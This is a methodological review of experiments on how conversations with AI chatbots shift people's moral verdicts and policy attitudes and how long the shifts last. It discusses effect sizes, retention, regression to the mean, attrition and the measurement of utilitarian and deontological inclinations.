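# How Much AI Shifts People's Moral Attitudes, and How Long the Shifts Last

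## What is measured when AI shifts a moral attitude?

Since late 2022, researchers have run experiments to test whether artificial intelligence changes people's moral views. In a typical experiment, a person rates how wrong an act is, or how strongly they support a policy, then talks with a chatbot for a few minutes and gives the rating again. Fewer research teams have asked the same people again weeks or months later. The chatbots run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot which way to shift the person's view, making it an "instructed persuader". In "ordinary use", nobody has told the system to persuade anyone.

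If AI changes what the public believes, the size and duration of the change matter in practice, because people often cite current public beliefs as a sign that morality has improved.

Suppose a national survey has asked every few years since the 1970s whether an employer may refuse to hire someone for belonging to a religious minority. The share of people who say no rises from 45% in the first round to 90% fifty years later, and historians and politicians cite the rise as moral progress. The survey result is then a certifying judgment, meaning a collective moral judgment that somebody cites as evidence that a moral change was progress. A panel of citizens or a group of experts can also make such a judgment. The term means only that people rely on the judgment, not that it is correct, so it matters what influenced it. A million people who reached the same answer separately are better evidence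 than a million who heard the same argument from the same chatbot, even if the argument was a good one.

### Four different measurements

"AI changes moral views" can mean at least four things, depending on what the experimenters asked.

Some studies ask for a verdict on one case. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one person. Participants read advice from ChatGPT and then answered whether the sacrifice was right. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead asked participants to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral it is for a manager to promote a relative who performs badly.

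A general moral inclination is harder to get at, because it has to come from many cases at once. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, wanted to know how far people judge by rules against harm (a deontological inclination) and how far by overall outcomes (a utilitarian one). They gave each person 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the harm brings about the better outcome, so the two ways of judging conflict. In the other ten the harm achieves too little to justify it, so both ways of judging reject it. The calculation then runs:

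- Utilitarian inclination U = share of harms rejected in the ten agreeing dilemmas, minus share rejected in the ten conflicting ones.
- Deontological inclination D = share rejected in the conflicting dilemmas, divided by (1 − U).

Someone who rejects nine of ten harms of the agreeing kind and six of ten of the conflicting kind has U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and D = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. D is undefined for a perfect utilitarian, who has U = 1, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude a few such people.

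Most of the large experiments measure attitudes to policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain how far they agreed with one of ten policy stances, and averaged three answers on 0 to 100 scales. Moral views may play a large or small part in such an attitude. Someone may oppose a policy because they think it is unjust, or only because they think it won't work.

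The last kind is a factual belief, meaning a person's confidence that a claim is true. The best-known case is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's work on conspiracy theories. Reason reported that conversations with AI cut people's confidence in these theories by about 20% for at least two months. Evidence can't settle a moral question, such as whether euthanasia is wrong, the way it can settle whether burning jet fuel could have weakened the steel in the Twin Towers, so applying the conspiracy result to moral questions without testing it there would be a guess.

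A shift on one of these measures often doesn't appear on another. Lyu and colleagues' chatbot, which reasoned from outcomes, raised people's utilitarian inclination, but that rise had no significant effect on their support for any of 11 policies. Teng and colleagues shifted how immoral people thought an act was, but found much weaker and less consistent changes in how severely they wanted to punish it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour, such as signing a real petition.

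### The standard experiment

Most researchers in this area aim for a study design with four parts, and Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders has all four.

A computer randomly assigned each participant to a persuasive or a control conversation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation. If participants had chosen for themselves, those already wavering might have picked the persuasive conversation, and the researchers would have mistaken their wavering for an effect of the conversation.

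Participants also rated their attitudes before and after the conversation. People differ from one another far more than any chatbot moves them, and knowing each person's first rating removes much of that noise. Krügel and colleagues did not collect a first rating. They could still compare people randomly assigned to read advice for the sacrifice with people assigned to read advice against it, but this comparison measures the difference between the effects of opposing advice, not how far anyone moved from their initial view.

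Asking people's views beforehand might reduce the shift a study measures, since people may stick to an answer they have just given. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, compared designs across six studies and found that asking beforehand made estimates much more precise, with little or no bias. A larger re-test with 13,163 US adults, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, found that effects were consistently but only slightly smaller when people had answered the question before. So before-and-after designs probably understate persuasion a little.

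Experiments include a control conversation because people's ratings change even without persuasion. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had people judge the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, with no intervention in between. According to a summary on the Imperfect Cognitions blog (2022), about 49% of the ratings changed at least slightly, and in 14% of cases people went from making a judgment to no longer making it. Without a control group, researchers would attribute all of these changes to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, and Teng and colleagues used questions like whether people prefer cats or dogs. Such chats also control for any effect of simply spending time with a chatbot. The immediate effect is the difference between the treated group and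 the control group just after the conversation.

In the follow-up, researchers ask the same people the same questions again, without a new conversation. Both groups have to take part, because the control group's ratings will have drifted too.

### Points, Cohen's d and retention

A point is one unit on a 0 to 100 attitude scale. Papers often write "percentage points", but a shift of five points does not mean that 5% of people changed sides. Nobody changes sides if everyone moves from 60 to 65, while the whole group does if everyone moves from 48 to 53. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two studies, AI moved attitudes by about 14 points on average, and 48% of the people who had opposed a stance supported it after talking with AI. Surveys that people cite as evidence of progress usually report how many people take each side, so a result in points needs converting before it can be compared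 with theirs.

Many psychology papers instead report Cohen's d, the difference between means divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is). This is ambiguous because there is more than one standard deviation to divide by.

The same average shift of 5 points can count as a small or a large effect, depending on which standard deviation it is divided by. If people's ratings of the issue have a standard deviation of 25 points, then d = 5 / 25 = 0.2, which is usually labelled a small effect. The shift can also be divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If most people moved by similar amounts, that might be only 6.25 points, so d = 5 / 6.25 = 0.8, a large effect.

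Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives an example in which the same one-point difference between two films' ratings yields a d of 1.13 if different people rated each film and 1.50 if the same people rated both. Lakens also warns that the labels small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8) are arbitrary.

When Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for leniency, average immorality ratings fell from 7.49 to 7.10 on a nine-point scale, and the paper reports a d of 0.735. A nine-point scale has eight steps, so the fall equals about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Dividing the 0.39-point fall by the average of the before and after standard deviations gives a d of roughly 0.45. Comparing the studies by d alone could easily lead a reader to conclude that this shift was larger than the 14-point shift Hackenburg and colleagues found.

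Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect in the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. Among those who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, a retention of 14% by the paper's unrounded figures. The uncertainty range for the later effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the true retention could plausibly be from about 3% to 26%. When a study reports that an effect "persisted", this usually means only that the effect was still distinguishable from zero, and most of it may have been lost.

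### How a shift can be spurious or overstated

Regression to the mean is the tendency of people selected for an extreme first answer to give a less extreme second one, even when nothing has influenced them. An extreme rating usually reflects both real opinion and chance (a misread sentence, a bad mood), and the chance part is unlikely to recur. *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that the problem is worse when measurements are noisy and when researchers follow up only people selected for their first score.

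Regression to the mean can be surprisingly large. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between people's first and second ratings. If answers to a moral question on a 0 to 100 scale had the same correlation, with the same average and spread both times, people who first answered 30 points above the average would give second answers averaging about 20 points above it. Their answers would drop by about 10 points without any persuasion.

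Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, showed that regression to the mean can look like social influence. They asked 13 students to rate 280 faces, and told them that the screen was displaying other students' average rating but that they would not be able to see it. The computer set these invisible averages above, below or equal to each student's own rating. Half an hour later the students rated the faces again, and the usual analysis found that they had "conformed" to the averages they hadn't seen. A face with a very high first rating had little room for a higher group rating, so it usually received a lower one, and its second rating was likely to be lower anyway. Once Yu and Chen took the first ratings into account, the effect vanished. However, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression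 toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, added a proper control group to the same kind of experiment and found that some real influence remained after they had removed the effect of regression to the mean.

Teng and colleagues' experiment has the same structure. Their chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so regression alone would move ratings in the direction the chatbot argued for. To check for this, the researchers also split the control ratings into high and low. Neither group had changed significantly after five minutes, which supports the immediate effect. But by the two-week follow-up the high control ratings had fallen too, although the control conversations were only about cats and dogs. The same caution applies to the 48% of opponents who were converted in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, since some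 people with low first ratings would have given higher ones later anyway. The comparison with human persuaders, who converted 24% to 34% of opponents, is safer because regression should affect the AI and human results alike.

Participants may also guess the hypothesis and answer to please the researcher, which psychologists call a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this by re-running five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and telling some of them what the researchers hoped to find. On average, this made no difference to the results, and even paying people to give the expected answer did not reliably produce it. A recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the likely impact is limited. Participants may fail to help the researcher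 because they are barely reading, an explanation that the blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) attributes to a researcher named Sood.

It's unclear how far this reassurance applies to AI conversations. Mummolo and Peterson's participants filled in impersonal surveys and mostly saw one version of the material, so the purpose was hard to guess. Someone who rates an act, argues about it with a chatbot for five minutes and then rates it again is much more likely to guess it. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness or inattention, which seems right. But this supports only the 1.9 points that remained. The other 11 may have been changes of opinion that faded, or answers that people never quite meant.

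Finally, the average effect can change because some participants drop out before the follow-up. If half of 100 participants moved by 20 points and the rest not at all, the average is 10. If everyone who moved returns but only half of the others do, the average among those 75 people is 13.3, even though nobody has changed their mind since. Retention therefore has to be calculated from the same people at both times, and even then it describes only those who came back. Teng and colleagues went from 53 participants to 47, Lyu and colleagues lost 34 of 160 over three rounds, and about 69% answered the follow-up in Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude studies. Dropouts bias a comparison most when they differ between groups. One way to address this is to calculate bounds by trimming the highest scores from the group that kept more people, then trimming the lowest scores instead, and checking whether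 the result holds both times. The immediate advantage for AI over humans that Hackenburg and colleagues found held under both bounds.

Researchers can create the same problem themselves by filtering participants after the treatment. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people and analysed the 767 who could afterwards identify both who had advised them and what the advice was. They had registered this rule in advance, so they didn't choose it to fit the results. But it removed people who had skimmed the advice, who were presumably the least influenced by it. The effect on everyone who saw the advice was therefore probably smaller than the published effect.

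## Does one piece of AI advice change moral verdicts?

In the simplest experiments, people read one piece of advice and give one verdict. Krügel and colleagues ran the first of this kind with ChatGPT in December 2022, three weeks after its release. They asked the chatbot several times, in a new conversation and with slightly different wording each time, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers for each side, and every participant read one of the six.

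Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In the bridge version, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept the first and reject the second, although both sacrifice one person to save five. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor". The experiment had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two advisers and three wordings.

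Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that the advice reversed the majority verdict in the bridge version. Of the people who read ChatGPT's advice to push the stranger, 63% said that pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice not to. When the same text came from the moral advisor, the shares were 72% and 17%. The 38-percentage-point gap for ChatGPT means that many people would have given the opposite verdict if they had read the opposite advice. The advice also changed verdicts in the switch version, but less.

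However, these shares include only the 41% of recruits who passed the two comprehension questions about the adviser and the advice. If the advice had no effect on anyone else, the gap across all recruits would be about 16 percentage points rather than 38.

The filter could even have created part of the effect. After giving their own verdict, participants had to say whether the advice had been for or against the sacrifice. Suppose 100 people in each group skim the advice, 30 of them approve of pushing, and those who can't remember the advice name their own view. The check would then keep the 30 who approve in the group advised to push and the 70 who disapprove in the group advised not to. Of these 200 people, everyone left in the first group would approve of pushing and nobody left in the second would, although the advice influenced no one. There's no evidence that participants guessed this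 way, but so many failed the check that even a little such guessing would matter. Comparing everyone as randomly assigned, including the people who failed, would settle the question.

The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show which advice moved people. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tried to address this in Japan. Of 111 people who got no advice, 50.5% approved of pulling the switch and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. Ikeda then gave 1,814 other people advice on one of four questions, two of which were the trolley dilemmas. In the switch version, verdicts moved in the direction of the advice. In the bridge version, they didn't change significantly. With roughly 110 people in each group, the study would very likely have detected a difference as large as the American one.

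Ikeda suggests that logical advice does little to overcome the revulsion people feel at pushing someone to their death. Ikeda also reports no comprehension filter like the one Krügel and colleagues used, which may matter. A lopsided starting point can't fully explain the result, because a recommendation did shift a lopsided majority on a non-moral question in the same study (which of two surgeons to choose). The comparison is imperfect because the people without advice answered a separate, earlier survey. Still, the reversal of the majority seems to generalize much less than the shift on the switch dilemma.

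### Advice without reasons

To test whether ChatGPT's arguments are what persuade people, Krügel and colleagues ran the bridge dilemma again in May 2023 and deleted the argument from some of the transcripts, leaving only the recommendation. The 1,269 people they analysed had all passed the same two comprehension questions. The table shows how many approved of pushing the stranger in each experiment.

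| Adviser and advice | Approve after advice to push | Approve after advice not to push | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with reasons (2022) | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| ChatGPT, with reasons (2022) | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| Moral advisor, with reasons (2023) | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor, without reasons (2023) | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT, with reasons (2023) | 70% | 27% | 43 |
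| ChatGPT, without reasons (2023) | 77% | 23% | 54 |

Advice without reasons influenced participants at least as much as advice with reasons, although they found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it included reasons (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues propose that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant, use any advice as an easy way out, and justify the advice after they have taken it. As evidence, they point out that people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it more plausible than people who followed identical advice from the moral advisor. On this account, people who don't see ChatGPT as a moral authority compensate by telling themselves that the advice was good.

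This fits the results, but the researchers didn't measure whether participants felt distress or whether the advice relieved it. The published version, *Justification optional*, says only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma".

Dilemmas that hardly trouble anyone offer one way to test the explanation. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked people in Britain about everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone promises to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then learns that it would fetch $300 online. In their third study, 663 people answered a dilemma like this on a 100-point scale, asked a chatbot their own questions, read its advice to choose the selfish option, and then answered again.

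Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. With sensible reasons, the published averages imply a shift of about 10 points. The 3-point difference could easily be chance, although a study of this size could also have missed a real benefit of several points. When the chatbot gave an absurd reason, that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if the price was too low, answers moved about 7 points away from its recommendation. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal, so it needs repeating. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if nothing looks obviously wrong.

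Few people would agonise over selling a laptop, so relief from an agonising choice can't be the whole reason bare advice works. Reasons may have added so little because participants already had them. Landes and colleagues' version without reasons restated the dilemma, including the fact that the online buyer would pay $100 more, which is the main reason to sell to that buyer. Likewise, people can see that five lives are more than one without ChatGPT pointing it out. A better test would use a case whose description doesn't reveal the most important consideration. If a bare recommendation still worked as well as one with reasons, that would be much clearer evidence that people were deferring.

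A Moscow experiment reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. Participants listened to a recorded robotic voice, which they believed was an AI, and then gave their own answers to 18 dilemmas. On 12 of them, the voice gave answers that most people would reject. Participants moved much closer to its answers when it justified them in a sentence or two. This is weak evidence against the two larger studies, because each group had only about 40 people and the paper describes its measure of conformity in two ways that are hard to reconcile.

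The results may still be consistent if reasons help when a recommendation looks wrong but add little when it already looks acceptable. In interviews, participants who had heard only the AI's answers, without reasons, dismissed it as soulless or badly trained.

### Knowing that the adviser is an AI

Telling people that the advice came from ChatGPT and not a human expert may weaken its influence somewhat, but it clearly doesn't cancel it, so mistaking the source can't fully explain why people follow the advice. In all three comparisons in the table, the gap was smaller when people knew the advice came from ChatGPT, by 17, 14 and 5 percentage points. Krügel and colleagues treat the two advisers as about equally influential because their tests found no significant difference. But the difference in the first experiment came very close to significance (p = 0.054), and all three differences point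 in the same direction.

Landes and colleagues got a similar result in their first study. They gave 189 people advice written by GPT-4o on six everyday dilemmas, and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read altruistic advice gave answers about 13 points more altruistic than people who read selfish advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but his name made no significant difference to their verdicts. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. The estimate of how much the label changed the advice's effect is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way, almost as much as the 13-point effect itself.

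The second study by Landes and colleagues, with 490 people, is more convincing. Before giving advice on the dilemma, the chatbot answered participants' own questions, either helpfully or uselessly. For example, it told one participant who asked about lazy teammates that daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant would help. Participants rated the useless chatbot far lower. Yet when it then gave sensible-sounding selfish advice, their answers moved by about 18 points, the same as for the helpful chatbot. The effect is probably smaller for everyday dilemmas in general, because the study used only two, both chosen because AI advice had worked on them in the first study. But this doesn't affect the comparison between the two chatbots.

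People can distrust an adviser and still move towards its advice. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes related work by Myers and Everett, in which part of the distrust comes from the kind of moral reasoning people expect from a machine.

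People don't seem to dislike the advice itself. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked 187 people, including MBA students, scholars and clergy, to rate answers to dilemmas from the New York Times column The Ethicist. Participants rated GPT-4's answers about as useful as the columnist's, and 57% preferred the AI's when they had to choose.

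Liu and Moore found in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* that people's willingness to act on an AI's verdict depended on how well the verdict fitted their prior beliefs and how positive they felt about AI in general.

### Do people notice the influence?

In Krügel and colleagues' study, 80% of participants said they would have given the same verdict without the advice. Their answers could be accurate, although they seem to greatly underestimate the advice's influence. If 44% of people would approve of pushing the stranger without advice, the advice would have to change the verdicts of at least 19% of people in each ChatGPT group to produce the approval rates of 63% and 25%. That is close to the share of participants, about 20%, who said they would have answered differently.

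The better evidence comes from what people thought their verdict would have been without the advice. Participants were randomly assigned their advice, so if they could discount it, both groups should have given about the same answers. Instead, the answers still depended on the advice in both dilemmas, and for ChatGPT's advice the difference between groups was not measurably smaller than in the actual verdicts. So the people who said they would have answered differently were apparently not, on the whole, the ones the advice had swayed. Some participants may have noticed the influence but been embarrassed to admit that a chatbot had changed their moral verdict. Participants were more willing to suspect influence on others. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

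Landes and colleagues' third study shows a similar mismatch. Participants were equally likely to say they would have given their answer regardless of the advice, whether it came with sensible reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons. Yet answers in the group given absurd reasons had moved in the opposite direction from those in the other two groups.

This makes it risky to rely on people's own reports of whether they were influenced. Ikeda counted people as influenced if their verdict differed from the one they said they would have given without advice. By this measure, people who worry about making wrong decisions were influenced more often, while trust in AI made no difference. Both results may instead reflect differences in who admits to following advice.

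### Changed answers and changed views

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose which side the advice would take. The effect may be much smaller when they don't. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers didn't tell the chatbot which choice to favour. Participants found it much more convincing than the human advisers, but average donations were £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and none of the differences was significant. Compared with no advice, talking to the AI could have changed donations by anything from a £10 fall to a £1 rise, so a real effect is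 still possible.

When the researchers asked the chatbot to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested an average of about £37, nearly the same as the human advisers, and it affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations. An adviser that mostly agrees with people won't move them far, at least not in a shared direction. The trolley participants, by contrast, read fixed advice that took no account of what they thought.

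Even when fixed advice changes a person's answer, their moral view may stay the same. The best evidence on this comes from a field study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), in which 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises with an adviser for three months. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Sacrificing the civilians meant fewer deaths overall. After they gave a first answer, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and 48% changed their answer. The same adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 93% of those who had changed their answer changed it again.

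The design has obvious limits. There was no group without advice, and everyone got the two recommendations in the same order, with the second closer to what many cadets had wanted in the first place. The robot and the human had similar effects, but 21 cadets are too few to establish that they were equally influential. And without a group that had just met the robot, the study can't show whether the three months made any difference. (One cadet with a human adviser wrote that he or she couldn't remember who it was.)

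But almost all of the changes followed the advice, first in one direction and then in the other, which random wavering wouldn't produce. Just over half of the cadets who had moved after the first recommendation returned to their original answer. The paper describes the other cadets' changes as lasting, which is too strong because they gave their final answers in the same survey. Of the roughly 20 cadets whose final answer differed from their first, all but one had moved towards protecting civilians, in line with the most recent advice.

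A cadet who had come to believe that the total number of deaths matters most would have had a reason to resist the second recommendation. A changed view should also carry over to other cases. Someone whom ChatGPT has convinced that it's right to push one person off a bridge to save five should feel at least some pull towards letting a surgeon kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. None of these researchers tested whether advice on one dilemma changed verdicts on another that came without advice, and none asked participants again on a later day. They measured how easily answers change in hard cases, where many people may not have had a settled view to begin with. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects they found are fairly short-lived, since people seemed to respond more to the recommendation than to the moral considerations behind it. A real conversation might have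 a more lasting effect. To find out, Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues questioned their participants again over the following weeks.

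## Do conversations change moral judgments for weeks?

Two studies released in April 2026 found that some change in people's judgments remained two weeks after they discussed moral questions with a chatbot. Lyu and colleagues had people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from outcomes, and the two groups still answered the dilemmas differently two weeks later. Teng and colleagues had people discuss everyday wrongs, such as nepotism, for five minutes each, and concluded that the effect had grown by the two-week follow-up.

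Lyu and colleagues' result is fairly solid, although the chatbots may have changed people's answers to those 20 dilemmas without changing their principles. Teng and colleagues' evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker than it looks. The effect's apparent growth seems to come from a statistical mistake, and most of the change that remained after two weeks could have happened without a chatbot.

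### Separating rules from outcomes

Someone who approves of pushing a stranger in front of a trolley may care a great deal about saving five lives, or may have little objection to killing. A single answer can't show which. In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) addressed this problem with process dissociation, a method developed for memory research. They used pairs of dilemmas in which the same kind of harm brings either a large benefit or a small one.

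*Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition* (Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo, 2020) describes a pair of dilemmas about time travel. In one version, killing the young Adolf Hitler would prevent the Second World War. In the other, a killing would only stop someone from kidnapping a child for ransom. Rules and outcomes conflict in the Hitler version (an "incongruent" case) and are supposed to agree in the kidnapping version (a "congruent" case).

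The formulas for utilitarian inclination (U) and deontological inclination (D) come from a simple model of how people answer. With probability U, a person decides by outcomes. If they don't, then with probability D they reject the act because it is harmful, and otherwise they accept it. This gives two equations:

- P(reject harm, congruent cases) = U + (1 − U) × D
- P(reject harm, incongruent cases) = (1 − U) × D

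Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves U. Dividing the incongruent rejection rate by (1 − U) then gives D.

Someone who rejects 80% of the congruent harms and 50% of the incongruent ones has a U of 0.30 and a D of about 0.71. These rates are fairly typical, since the 1,010 people in Kunnari and colleagues' sample rejected 76% of the congruent harms and 43% of the incongruent ones.

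Suppose a chatbot raises this person's U to 0.50 and leaves D alone. They would reject 86% of the congruent harms and 36% of the incongruent ones, so they would be stricter about pointless harm and more willing to accept useful harm. If the chatbot instead raised D to 0.90 and left U alone, they would reject 93% and 63%. Both rates would rise by 13 percentage points, so they would reject both pointless and useful harm more often.

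### The same dilemmas two weeks later

Lyu and colleagues registered their plan in advance and used ten pairs of dilemmas. Participants first judged all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with their chatbot, for two or three exchanges on average, and then gave their own verdict. Two weeks after that, they judged the same 20 dilemmas alone again.

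The table shows the average scores of the 124 people in the final sample. The scores are in standardised units, where 0 is roughly the average over the whole study and 1 is about one standard deviation.

| Score | Chatbot | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (U) | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Utilitarian (U) | Deontological | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
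| Deontological (D) | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological (D) | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |

Each chatbot mostly raised the inclination that matched its own principles and had little effect on the other. The gap in U between the two groups had a Cohen's d of 0.98 just after the conversations and 0.73 two weeks later, so about 74% of it remained. The gap in D fell from 0.90 to 0.53, so about 59% remained. Lyu and colleagues describe this as "only slight decay", which is reasonable for U but not for D.

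They also conclude that utilitarian changes last longer than deontological ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Among people who had talked to the matching chatbot, U fell by 0.16 over the two weeks and D fell by 0.23, a tiny difference for groups of about 60 people. The remaining gaps are also uncertain, because with groups of this size, a d of 0.53 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9.

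Still, some of the effect clearly lasted. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so regression to the mean and practice with the dilemmas should affect both groups equally and can't explain why the groups still differed.

The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so it measured the difference between two opposing influences. The effect of a single chatbot should be smaller. Lyu and colleagues' second study had no follow-up, but it did include people who judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with them, people who had just talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on U (d = 0.67), and people who had just talked to the deontological chatbot scored lower (d = 0.75). The gap between the two chatbots on U was therefore about twice the effect of either one.

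The 34 dropouts are a smaller worry. Anyone who left before the second round couldn't have biased the comparison, because the researchers hadn't yet assigned them a chatbot. Even if all 34 left later and the chatbots had no lasting effect on any of them, the gaps for the full group would still be roughly 0.6 for U and 0.4 for D.

The analysis excluded perfect utilitarians because D is undefined for them. This may have hidden some of the utilitarian chatbot's effect, since anyone it completely persuaded would have been excluded. But the exclusion removed only one person in the first study and four in the second.

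### New principles or new answers?

Lyu and colleagues argue that people internalised the chatbots' arguments rather than merely complying. The scores from just after the conversations can't establish this, because someone who copied the deontological chatbot's advice on every case would reject all 20 harms and get a D of 1 without adopting any principle. A single piece of advice can change people's verdicts on a hard dilemma, so 20 pieces should change the total.

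The follow-up is better evidence because participants had no chatbot to comply with. But they answered the same 20 questions again, so they may have remembered some of their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent, or remembered what the chatbot had said about a particular story. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who also had people judge the same dilemmas repeatedly, changed the characters' names between the first two rounds to make the stories harder to recognise. A follow-up with entirely new dilemmas would be a much stronger test, since a changed view should carry over to them.

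There is also some doubt about whether U and D measure general inclinations. In favour of the method, Conway and Gawronski found that mental load lowered U without affecting D, and a procedure designed to increase empathy raised D without affecting U, so the two scores do seem to respond to different things.

However, Kunnari and colleagues found that the scores are very noisy measures of individuals. They repeatedly split the dilemmas into two sets, calculated everyone's U and D from each set, and checked whether the results agreed. The estimated reliability was 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D, where 1 would be perfect consistency. The typical correlation between two dilemmas was only 0.06, so whether someone accepts one harm barely predicts whether they will accept another.

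Much of this noise averages out over 60 people, so it doesn't undermine the difference between Lyu and colleagues' groups. But it makes the word "inclination" less convincing. If people's answers to different dilemmas have so little in common, a chatbot could raise the total score by changing many separate answers without changing any general inclination.

### From dilemmas to policies

If the chatbots changed something more general, people's answers to questions they hadn't discussed should change too. Lyu and colleagues' second study comes closest to testing this. In it, 274 US participants either discussed the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots or judged them alone. Everyone then read 11 proposed policies, such as abortion freedom, gun restrictions, compulsory military service and the use of torture on terrorists. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they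 were to vote for it, both on seven-point scales.

According to Lyu and colleagues, the deontological chatbot, by raising D, reduced people's agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction in agreement was 0.52 points, for abortion freedom. Several other reductions were barely distinguishable from zero.

However, these are indirect effects, not the total effects most readers would assume. The total effect of the chatbot on support for a policy is the average support among people who talked to it minus the average among people who didn't. An indirect effect is how much the chatbot raised D, multiplied by the difference in support associated with a one-unit increase in D. For abortion, the chatbot raised D by 0.63, so an indirect effect of −0.52 implies that participants who were one unit higher in D supported abortion freedom about 0.83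 points less, other things equal (0.63 × −0.83 = −0.52).

Only the first of these numbers comes from random assignment. The link between D and policy views is a correlation, and it may exist for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Conway and Gawronski found that people with a higher D tend to be more religious, and religious people are more likely to oppose abortion. Talking to a chatbot about dilemmas can raise someone's D without making them more religious, so their view of abortion may not change.

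The calculation could give an indirect effect of −0.52 even if the chatbot and control groups supported abortion freedom equally, because a direct effect of +0.52 would cancel it out. The deontological chatbot also lowered U substantially, which might have separately shifted policy views in either direction. The total effects would show the overall change in support, but Lyu and colleagues' main results list only the indirect effects.

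The indirect effects all point the same way, which is also odd, because rules against harm would seem to count against torture and the death penalty, but not obviously against restricting guns. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with a stronger deontological inclination avoid actively endorsing change because they could be responsible for any harm it does. A simpler explanation is that some people tend to say no in surveys. A higher D means saying no to more of the harms in the dilemmas, useful or not, so these people would get a high D and also reject most of the policies, whatever they were.

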